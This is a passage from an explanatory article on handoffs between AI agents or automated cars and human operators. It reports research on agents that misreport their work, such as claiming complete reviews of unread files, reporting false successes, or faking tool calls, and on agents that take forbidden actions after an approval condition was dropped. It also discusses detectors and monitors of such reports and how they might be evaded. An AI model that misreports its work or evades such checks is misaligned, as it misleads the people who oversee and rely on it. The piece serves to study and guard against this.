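| Repeated assurances that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| The condition became part of an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
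| Compression that kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral did but led to about half as many forbidden actions, possibly because a compressed handoff leaves the reader short of information, while a deferral seems to give them permission to decide. For example, a reader may take the responsible-sounding "Please confirm approval as appropriate" to mean that their own confirmation is enough.

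The researchers created these pressures on purpose, so the percentages don't show how often agents weaken a condition in ordinary use. Studies of context compaction come closer to measuring that. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. On average, the agents' first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they lost descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its code to see what it was building, but a rule that appears only in the conversation is lost when the summary omits it.

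*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that deleted ten emails without approval after a summary dropped a user's condition. In real coding work, at most 28.6% of the conditions users had set survived summarization. One of the paper's remedies is to extract the conditions and keep them separate from the summary. The migration agent could similarly copy the approval rule word for word into every new version of its record.

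Sun and colleagues also tried repairing 64 damaged handoffs, running each through two setups of the acting model. Without repair, the model recognised the condition in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When they restored all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to 0%.

The fall to zero is less surprising given that the researchers had told the acting model to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats, and that the repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action. Their comparison of partial repairs is more useful to someone writing a record. Adding only the prerequisite reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the stop status reduced them to 0%. The writer therefore has to add "do not run the switch" to "the owner's approval is missing".

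The other three fields affect what the engineer does next. An engineer who knows only that the switch is forbidden can't get approval, because they don't know who can give it. If the record doesn't include a safe alternative either, they may look for a way around the rule.

### When a safe action hides a damaged record

In a further test, Sun and colleagues left the 64 damaged handoffs as they were and told the acting model to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter checks reduced them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged, so anyone who looked only at the final actions would have wrongly concluded that the handoffs worked.

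Suppose the company's deployment tool refuses any database switch without a recorded approval. The engineer reads in the agent's record that approval is a formality and tries to run the switch, but the tool blocks it. No customer notices anything, and the team sees no reason to change how its agent writes records. The next week, a colleague follows the same record but changes the settings by hand, which the tool doesn't check.

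Salle and colleagues found that the task scores of two leading models barely changed when they had to summarise their work more often, even though the summaries were losing rules. To know whether its records are sound, a team therefore has to compare them with the original instructions as well as check the outcome.

### What may carry over to people

In *Handoff Debt* and the experiments by Sun and colleagues, only models continued work from these records, so the percentages are not estimates of what an engineer would do.

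The damage to the records probably affects human readers too, because it happens before anyone reads them. If the agent leaves out a failed attempt or turns a requirement into a remark, a human gets the same incomplete text. People may also spoil finished work, as Devstral did, when nobody tells them it is finished.

The effects on a human reader are much less certain. Unlike the acting models, an engineer may know that the company never treats approvals as formalities, or may phone the database's owner. A model also processes all 10,000 characters it receives, while an engineer at the end of the day may read only the first and last paragraphs. The ranking of the four forms of record could therefore change, and the full log would probably lose its lead if it took an hour to read.

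In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026), people did part of a task under time pressure and interruptions, then wrote a report for a successor. Software combined each report with the system's logs, marked the source of each fact and flagged contradictions. Across 13 task states, the combined reports preserved more useful information than either source alone. They also contained much less misinformation than reports from a language model that simply summarised both sources.

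Here too, nobody resumed the work. Bishop and colleagues estimated how much searching each report would save an imaginary reader, so we don't know whether real readers would understand the reports. The people's reports included advice on strategy that no log contained, while the logs were better for exact facts. This division of labour still makes sense for agents. An agent can take counts and times from the logs, add its own judgements and mark which is which.

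### A bad record and a good one

In the migration, suppose the agent has copied 411,380 of 412,000 customer records and stopped before the switch. It might write:

> The migration is nearly finished. I copied the customer records to the new database, and the checks passed. A few records needed special handling. The database owner hasn't given approval yet, but this should be a formality. The next step is to run the switch so that the applications use the new database.

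This is easy to read, and most of it is roughly true, since the agent copied 99.8% of the records and its checks passed. But an engineer who follows it will run the switch without approval. The applications will then fail to find 620 customers, and anyone who changed their address after the copy will see the old one.

A better record of the same job would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
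| Decision needed | Ask the owner of the customer database to approve or refuse the switch. Decide how to store 620 long phone numbers. |
| Binding conditions | Do not run the switch. The database's owner has not approved it, and nobody else can. Until then, leave the applications on the old database. Even with approval, first add the missing records and bring the copy up to date. |
| Goal | Move all customer records to the new database, then switch the applications to it without losing data. |
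| Current state at 14:10 | The applications are using the old database normally. The copy dates from 11:40 and lacks later changes. Nothing is still running. |
| Work done | Copied 411,380 of 412,000 records. |
| Work checked | Compared 2,000 copied records with the originals and found no differences. Did not test the applications with the new database. |
| Failed attempts | The new database rejected 620 records because their phone numbers were too long. Shortening the numbers lost digits, so the agent deleted those copies. |
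| Uncertainty | The billing system may also read the old database. The agent had no access to check. |
| What can be undone | Deleting the copy affects no customers. After the switch, customers' changes go only to the new database, so switching back would lose them. |

The good record is about four times as long but takes only about a minute to read. Its second row contains all four fields of the binding condition: the switch is forbidden, it needs approval, only the owner can give that approval, and the applications can stay where they are in the meantime. The bad record also mentions the owner and the approval, but it omits the prohibition and the fallback, and its last sentence is an instruction to make the forbidden switch.

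The details in the other rows also change what the engineer does. An engineer could take "the checks passed" to mean that the applications work with the new database, which the agent never tested. "Special handling" obscures a decision the engineer has to make, which is probably to allow longer phone numbers in the new database. Because the record gives the time of the copy, an engineer who gets the owner's approval the next morning will know that almost a day of customers' changes is still missing.

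## Checking that the explanation is true

An agent could write the good migration record without having compared any customer's details, and the engineer would see the same table. Three questions help check whether such an account is true, and an account can pass one and fail another.

One check is whether the system's own records support the account. If the account says the agent compared 2,000 customer records, the logs should contain that comparison. Another check is whether the account omits anything important. An agent that wrote only "Copied 411,380 records" would be accurate, but the engineer wouldn't learn that 620 customers are missing.

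The last check is whether the stated reason actually produced the behaviour. The agent may write that it stopped because the approval was missing, when it had really used up its allotted steps. The approval is missing, so the false explanation does the engineer no harm today. But if the agent is allowed more steps next week, it might run the switch without approval.

The engineer can often use logs to check whether a claim has support. Finding an omission also requires the original request, because logs don't show what should have happened. The reason given in the explanation is the hardest part to check, because a log of an agent's actions doesn't show what caused them.

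### Reviews that leave files unread

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents accurately report how much of a job they have done. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of whether a payments service is ready for release. In each job, the agent had to review a folder of files and report how it had covered them. The files were short enough to fit in every model's context window, and the researchers did not break the agents' tools or pressure the agents to lie.

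Twelve models did each job 20 times, except for one model that refused the three code reviews on security grounds. This left 1,140 runs. Software used the logs to identify which files had reached the agent, with a lenient standard: a file counted if the agent had received even one line found in no other file. Another model then compared the agent's report with the list of files. Each job also contained planted defects for the agent to find.

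| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models were no more likely to disclose unread files than less capable models from the same company.

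Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file. This is mostly what one would expect from not reading, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the evidence had reached them and 1.8% when it hadn't. The 1.8-fold ratio is only a rough measure of the harm because it pools five jobs whose defects were not equally hard to find. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone still had to look.

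A reader sees only the report and has to guess which row of the table it belongs to. If every agent that read something from every file reported no gap, then 366 + 213 + 409 = 988 reports disclose no gap, and 622 of them, or 63%, are misleading. This is an assumption, because Smyth and colleagues did not sort the complete runs by what the agents disclosed. If some of those agents did mention a gap, perhaps because they had only skimmed a file, the misleading share would be higher than 63%.

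Before opening the report, a reader could estimate a 32% chance that the agent had covered every file. If the report discloses no gap, that estimate rises only to 37%. An explicit claim of complete coverage is hardly better evidence, since 409 such claims were false and at most 366 were true.

These rates apply to demanding jobs. The researchers used large, nested folders because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The results therefore don't show that 63% of all clean reports are misleading, but a migration that takes an agent all morning is closer to these jobs than to a quick edit.

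Two obvious remedies did not solve the problem. Requiring agents to split the work among subagents led them to cover more files, but 83% to 100% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models wrote misleading reports for 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

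### False claims in everyday coding

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each with the agent's records up to that point. They counted a statement about the agent's own work as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and more than one in 100 of those.

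They separately classified 339 claims that the agent conceded were wrong after a user challenged them. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of these, misreported a measurement or a check in 13.3%, given a faulty technical explanation in 12.4%, and credited work or evidence to the wrong thing in 8.3%. The true share of faulty explanations may be higher, because users can only challenge errors they notice, and a failed program is easier to notice than a wrong theory about why it failed.

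Many of the false claims came with real evidence that supported a different claim. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the change the user was waiting for had not arrived. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. An engineer who asked these agents for proof would have received genuine test results, and would still have had to ask which version the tests covered, and where.

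Correcting such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. The recorded time excludes the gaps before each of the user's messages, when people were reading, thinking and typing. Both measures cover only the errors that somebody caught.

### How well software can catch them

Yang and colleagues then built a detector, FaithDetector, on the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the agent's earlier records, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each with the evidence, guided by the kinds of error the researchers had found. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% when the same model received only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

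Macro-F1 combines several kinds of mistake into one number. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, here 90.93%. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it catches, here 86.98%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × 90.93 × 86.98 ÷ (90.93 + 86.98) = 88.91%.

The same calculation for the faithful claims gives 97.21%, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, (88.91 + 97.21) ÷ 2 = 93.06%. Giving both classes equal weight matters because most claims are faithful. A detector that labeled every claim faithful would classify 79% of these claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be 44%.

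The percentages work out to the following counts, which are easier to use:

| | FaithDetector | One-sentence request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

About 21% of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with only 3% of those that passed FaithDetector, which is a large improvement for an engineer who has no time to check everything. Asking a strong model whether a report is honest works much less well and missed 40% of the unfaithful claims.

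The detector checks only what the agent wrote, so it cannot flag what the agent leaves out. A report that mentioned the 411,380 copied records but not the 620 missing ones could pass. Yang and colleagues drew both the error types and the test reports from the same collection of public projects, and they caution that the detector may not do as well on private company code. They also warn that if developers train agents to satisfy an imperfect detector, the agents may learn to evade it.

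### When to believe an agent about its own failures

An agent's claims of success need closer checking than its admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents. The researchers checked the final reports from the building and improving jobs against the logs, the finished product and the test feedback. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on improved ones. In all nine, the agent had claimed to have completed something. The records did not contradict any report in which an agent admitted partial failure.

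These agents produced agents with the same fault. Of 33 extended versions of existing agents, 13 reported outcomes that were inconsistent with their own logs or state. One reported that its run was complete although four of the five required kinds of output were empty in every test case.

Nine contradicted reports are not many, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because graders can't always tell finished work from a convincing summary. Such training would discourage admissions of failure, which makes them more credible. The engineer can therefore usually believe "did not test the applications" and spend the time checking "compared 2,000 records". But an admission can still be incomplete. "620 records failed" may cover only the records that the agent looked at, and others may have failed too.

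### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this text shouldn't be taken as a direct view of why the agent did something unless someone has checked it. They call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the result. If a researcher reverses a step and the model still gives the same answer, that step probably didn't affect it.

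A common test is to add a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a question. If the model gives a different answer without the hint, the hint must have influenced it, and an honest explanation would include that influence. Barez and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the other cases, the models justified the hinted answer as though they had worked it out themselves.

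Models can also misdescribe how they reached a correct answer. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it found the answer, the model described carrying digits from column to column.

Later work qualifies these findings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Zaman and Srivastava, who point out that a model may fail to mention a hint because a limited computing budget left its reasoning incomplete. Hint tests can therefore exaggerate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and other evidence that models keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*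 (2026) also links the reasoning's causal role to the task's difficulty.

For the migration, this suggests that the agent's working notes on how to copy 412,000 records are probably a fair guide to what it did, because it could hardly have done the job without them. The line in the handoff record about why it stopped is much weaker evidence, because the agent wrote it after stopping and didn't need it to stop.

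A team can test a stated reason by changing the factor that supposedly mattered. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a version of this test in which researchers alter the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implied. In the migration, the team would run a copy of the job with the owner's approval already on file. If the agent still stops before the switch, the missing approval was not its reason, or not its only one.

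The test requires a safe copy of the whole set-up, and it has to be run several times because agents don't behave identically each time. The engineer who has to act this afternoon only needs to confirm that the approval is missing. The test is worth running for a team that wants to rely on the agent to stop next time.

Some people rely on stated reasons without checking them. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. Of the 37 on autonomous systems, 14 used the chains of thought to interpret the model and based central claims on that interpretation.

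### Translating what happens inside the model

Another approach is to ignore what the model writes and examine its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn a list of these numbers into a written description, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. In the versions the researchers evaluated, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

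The researchers checked some descriptions by changing the model's activity. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyme, the description suggested that the model was planning to end the line on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the edited version back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". This kind of steering worked only about half the time.

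The translations also contain made-up details. A translation of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details are often wrong when the general theme is right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations for several neighbouring words. They treat the translations as hypotheses to confirm by other methods, so a translation might suggest that an agent stopped because of its step limit but wouldn't prove that this was the reason.

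In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced a change of direction for Anthropic's research on the inner workings of models. The team had long aimed to understand those workings fully, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

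Methods that examine a model's internal activity are becoming more necessary, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An engineer who rents an agent over the internet usually can't see its internal activity, so the logs and the changed-input test remain the practical options.

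### Deriving a car's reason from its planner

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties in a car by having the software use one condition to both trigger the handoff and supply the message. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) proposed such a design in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, before their experiment with the tablet players. The design relies on a planner, a program that works out where a sequence of actions would lead.

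The planner has a simplified model of the world, made up of facts, such as the car's position and speed, and actions, such as accelerating or changing lanes. It simulates the car's intended route in this model. A second program then compares the predicted states with formal descriptions of dangerous situations. It rates the route as more critical if it finds more of these situations or if they are more serious.

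At the roadworks, the matching description might be "the car's lane ends, and there are no markings that the car can follow". The planner looks for a route that avoids the danger. If it finds none, the car requests a takeover, and a language generator turns the matching description into a sentence for the driver. The stated reason is then the real reason by design. But engineers have to describe every kind of danger in advance, and the driver will hear nothing useful about any they didn't think of.

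Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020), in *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling*, proposed a method that discovers the dangers by simulation:

1. The software picks many possible control inputs at random and simulates what would follow from each, with a score for how well it turns out.
2. It groups the simulated outcomes with similar scores.
3. It estimates how likely each group is from the share of simulations that fall into it. A group that is both likely and low-scoring is a possible failure.
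4. It looks for the shortest combination of ready-made descriptions, such as "in right lane" and "near cones", that covers the situations in the group. That combination becomes the explanation.

If 200 of 1,000 simulations end with the car hitting the cones, for example, the car would estimate a 20% chance of that failure and label it accordingly. But the method groups outcomes by how bad they are rather than by cause. Hitting the cones and hitting the van alongside might score similarly and be grouped together under a label that explains neither well. The label is also limited to descriptions that engineers have supplied.

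Neither paper reports results with drivers, so the case for both methods rests on their logic. The planner and the simulations also both work from the car's model of the road, so if that model is wrong, the explanation can be wrong however carefully the reason is derived. Suppose the map shows the right lane closed, but the crew moved the cones to the left lane overnight. The car says "Right lane closed", which matches the planner's records, and the driver steers left into the cones.

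Barez and colleagues imagine a car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign. An explanation based on that classification would match the car's records but be wrong about what was on the road.

To catch this kind of error, the car has to compare its model with a source that the planner did not use. If the reason came from the map, the cameras can confirm it once the cones are in view. If the two disagree, the car can use a vaguer message that is true either way, such as "Lane closed ahead". Before release, engineers can replay recorded drives and compare each message with what was on the road. This is slow because people have to label the recordings, and it covers only recorded situations.

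### Warnings written by a language model

Software can misstate a correct reason when putting it into words. Fixed templates avoid this but can't cover every combination of hazards, so some researchers now have language models write the warnings. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (Inoshita, 2026) evaluates such warnings for drivers who are tired, upset or distracted. Software recognises the traffic, the car's movement and the driver's emotion and behaviour from camera footage, combines them into a risk score, and passes the results to a language model, which writes the message.

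Inoshita scores each message on whether its tone fits the risk, whether its content fits the situation, how concise it is, how much mental effort it demands and how acceptable a driver would find it. Simple rules and a model acting as judge produce the scores. Three judge models agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.80 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Messages based on all the recognised information fitted the situation 9.1% better than messages from fixed rules.

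None of the five scores measures whether the explanation is true. A short, calm and relevant-sounding warning could do well on most of them even if the cameras had misread the scene, and judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Such an error might arise from the way the system calculates risk, which is to multiply the danger of each recognised state by the software's confidence in it. Dozing off has a danger of 1.0 and making a phone call 0.8. Before weighting, dozing detected with 40% confidence therefore adds 0.4 to the risk, while a phone call detected with 90% confidence adds 0.72. As a result, a driver who may be asleep could get a milder warning than one who appears to be on the phone.

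The study does offer a useful way to locate mistakes. Inoshita gives the language model either the correct description of the scene or the recognition software's description. If a message is bad even with the correct description, the fault is in the writing, but if it is bad only with the software's description, the fault is in the recognition. Designers of takeover requests could do the same with the roadworks, first giving the model the true layout of the cones and then the car's estimate of it.

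### A procedure for checking a handoff

For a handoff that allows minutes or hours, these findings suggest a procedure in three steps: tie each claim to a record, mark how well established it is, and have something other than the author verify it. In the migration, the first two steps might produce this:

| Claim | Mark | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the 620 shortened copies | Done | Log of the delete command |
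| 2,000 copied records match the originals | Checked | Output of the comparison at 12:30, with the list of records |
| Only the company's own applications use the old database | Assumed | None, because the agent had no access to the billing system |
| The applications work with the new database | Not done | None |

Tying claims to records is easy if the agent's tools log every command automatically. Each link should identify the version and the time, because several of the false claims that Yang and colleagues found came from real tests of the wrong version. Ideally, the relevant line of output should appear beside the claim. In one of their cases, an agent reported "All clean" based on a line that showed only that a check had run. A reader who saw that line could have spotted the mistake.

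An operator can't check an agent's explanation against records that the agent can change. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Tools should therefore write their logs where the agent can read but not edit them.

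Marking the claims adds perhaps a minute of reading. The agent chooses the marks, so it can still get them wrong. It helps to count a claim as "checked" only if it links to the output of a check. An agent might also mark everything "assumed" out of caution. That record wouldn't be false, but the engineer would have to redo work that was already sound.

Even when the agent's "checked" is true, errors may remain. If the agent chose its 2,000 records at random and found no differences, the engineer can be 95% confident that the error rate among the copies is below 0.15% (the solution for *p* of (1 − *p*)^2000 = 0.05). That could still mean errors for up to about 600 customers. If the agent compared the first 2,000 records in the list instead, the engineer learns much less about the rest.

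An ordinary program is the cheapest check. It can count the rows in both databases in seconds and doesn't depend on anyone's wording, but it can't judge whether "the migration is complete" is a fair description. A second model with access to the logs can judge that, but it will miss some errors and raise some false alarms, and it may miss the same things as the model that did the work. A person who knows the company's systems may notice what both would miss, but a person's time is the most expensive.

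The verifier, whether a person or a program, should list what the original request required before reading the agent's account. A verifier that starts from the account will test its claims but miss whatever the agent left out, including any requirement that has gradually been reduced to a remark.

The engineer can't verify everything this thoroughly and should start with the claims that support a step nobody can undo, which here is the switch. That means asking the database's owner directly about the approval, counting the rows again just before switching, and finding out whether the billing system uses the old database. The engineer can check the deletion of the 620 shortened copies later.

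A driver with five seconds to take over can check the explanation only by looking at the road, for example to see which lane has the cones in it. The car's designers therefore have to do more thorough checks beforehand. During testing, they can log the condition that triggered each takeover request, compare it with what was actually on the road, and remove any message that is wrong too often.

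## Confirming who has control and what the operator has understood

The handoff is complete only when the operator has control, knows they have it, and understands enough to use it. Even a true explanation fails if the driver doesn't hear it or misunderstands it. The log may record that the car played "Take over! Right lane closed", even though the driver mistook the message for a sound from the game they were playing. Another driver may hear every word and still expect the car to steer until it reaches the first cones.

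### The steps of a closed loop

In closed-loop communication, the sender waits for a reply and checks it before relying on it. A full loop for a handoff has six steps. At the roadworks, with 30 s to spare, they might go like this:

1. Offer: the car requests a takeover and gives the reason, but keeps steering.
2. Acknowledgement: the driver presses a button, which shows that the request arrived.
3. Restatement: the car asks which lane is open and the driver says "left", which is some evidence of understanding.
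4. Transfer: the driver starts to steer, the car stops steering, and a tone and the display confirm that the driver has control.
5. Support: the car keeps giving some help for a few seconds.
6. Fallback: if the driver doesn't reply, the car repeats the request more insistently and then brings itself to a stop.

In the migration, the engineer accepts the job, writes back that nobody may run the switch until the database's owner approves it, and takes over the agent's access so that they can't both change the data. The agent stays available for questions. If nobody accepts the job, the request goes to a colleague and the applications stay on the old database, because silence should never count as approval.

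Support matters because drivers often steer erratically just after a takeover. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a design from Delft University of Technology that might steady their steering. When the driver grips the wheel, the automation stays on but reduces its steering force to about that of a lane-keeping assistant, which still lets the driver change lanes. The car must then make clear that the driver is in charge, because a gentle pull on the wheel could make the driver think the car is still driving.

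### How pilots pass the controls

A training aircraft has two sets of controls, so the instructor and student could both be flying it, or neither could be. *Positive transfer of controls* (2008) describes the exchange that US instructors use to prevent this. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. One of them also checks visually that the other has the controls. AOPA's *Positive exchange of controls* describes a matching exchange for when the instructor takes back control.

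The third sentence may seem unnecessary, but without it the student can't be sure that the instructor heard the reply and has let go.

Pilots also have rules for the moment of transfer. In SPHAIR's *Change of Controls*, from a Swiss pilot training programme, the pilot who is flying holds the controls until the other has taken over and confirmed it. Both pilots briefly have their hands on the controls, which is safer than neither having them. The US Navy manual *T-34C Contact* tells pilots to say "controls" instead of "it" or "aircraft", and not to assume that a bump of the stick is a transfer. A driver's knee can also bump a steering wheel, so a car shouldn't give up control at the slightest movement.

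A pilot needs to know when to stop asking a colleague who doesn't answer. Global Aerospace's *My Aircraft!* describes its writer's personal limit. If the pilot flying is low, slow or manoeuvring and ignores two warnings that the aircraft is off course, the writer says "my aircraft" and takes the controls.

All of this confirms very little beyond who is flying. A student can say "I have the flight controls" without having noticed that the aircraft is descending.

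### A transfer that nobody announced

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), describes how the pilot who was flying turned off automatic speed control without realising it.

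The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot selected a different autopilot mode, but the aircraft started climbing because it was below the altitude set on the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, but pulling the levers back put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

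Cox, who worked on the investigation, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots believed the autothrottle would maintain the approach speed of 137 knots. The engines stayed at idle for 70 s while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots. Nobody pushed the thrust levers forward until 28 s after the speed dropped below 137 knots. The day was clear, and lights by the runway showed that the aircraft was too low.

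The pilots' mistake is an example of mode confusion, in which an operator believes that a system is in one mode when it is in another. The name of the mode probably contributed to the mistake, since the pilots expected the autothrottle to hold the speed.

The handoff also required no acknowledgment. When the pilot moved the levers, responsibility for speed passed from the automation to him, and the only notice was the word HOLD in green on a display in front of each pilot. The crew's own confirmation process had failed a little earlier, when the pilot selected the new autopilot mode without making the callout that the airline's procedures required. The other pilot was probably busy with the flaps and did not notice the selection.

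An acknowledgement alone might not have saved the pilots. Cox found that many 777 pilots did not know the autothrottle could become dormant in this way. The aircraft had a feature that re-engaged the autothrottle at low speed, but it did not work in HOLD, and the training slides didn't mention this exception. A pilot could have read "HOLD" aloud and still expected the engines to speed up. Restating the situation to a colleague wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, because all three pilots shared it. A message such as "Autothrottle not controlling speed" would have made it clear that they had to control the speed themselves.

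The airline and the investigators disagreed about how much to blame the design. Claims Journal (2014) reports that Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that their belief was reasonable and asked for an audible warning. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the approach first among the causes. Its list of contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and poor descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. It also saw a need for a low-speed alert for landing that would account for the aircraft's height and the engines' response time.

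Steering and braking are separate functions in a car, so a driver who taps the brake to take over may assume that the car is still steering. The confirmation should therefore name what the driver now controls, as in "You are steering and braking".

### Restating the case in hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. Amy Starmer and her team developed the I-PASS method for these handoffs in 2011, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the doctor coming on duty restates the case. For example, they might say that the child in bed four is stable, needs a blood test at ten, and should see a senior doctor if her breathing gets worse. If they leave out the blood test, the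 outgoing doctor can correct them before going home.

Starmer and colleagues tested the method in a study of trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals, published in 2014. It covered 10,740 admissions, some before the hospitals introduced I-PASS and some after. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell from 4.7 to 3.3. These are the reductions of 23% and 30% that *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites. (Other papers differ slightly. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* gives a 26% fall in errors, and *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)* counts 11 centres.)

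The study can't show how much of this improvement came from the restatement, because the hospitals introduced training, the five-part method and an electronic handoff tool together. Doctors may have made fewer mistakes because the written handoffs were more complete, for example. Measuring the effect of the restatement, which is the last part of the method, would require comparing hospitals that use all five parts with hospitals that use only the first four.

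Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handoffs from a period ending 18 months after training. Eight of nine quality measures improved, but outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. Those outcomes have many causes besides handoffs, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

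### Spoken handoffs between drivers

Clark, Stanton and Revell, at the University of Southampton, looked to hospitals, airlines and power stations for experience that might help car designers. Their *Review of Handover Tools and Techniques in High-Risk Shift-Work Domains* identifies 19 handover strategies. They tested several in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, with one person playing the part of the automated car.

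Forty people, in pairs of strangers, sat in a driving simulator with two steering wheels and took turns to drive along a motorway. About once a minute, an experimenter tapped the current driver on the shoulder, and that driver handed over to the other. The pairs used four methods:

- Read-back: the current driver went through a checklist of hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action, and the other driver repeated each item.
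- Guided questions: the current driver asked about the same items, such as what was in the left lane, and the other driver looked and answered.
- Open questions: the incoming driver asked whatever they wanted to know.
- Countdown: the current driver counted down from 60 s and gave no information about the road.

| Comments afterwards | Read-back | Guided questions | Open questions | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
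| Safe | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Inefficient | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Frustrating | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

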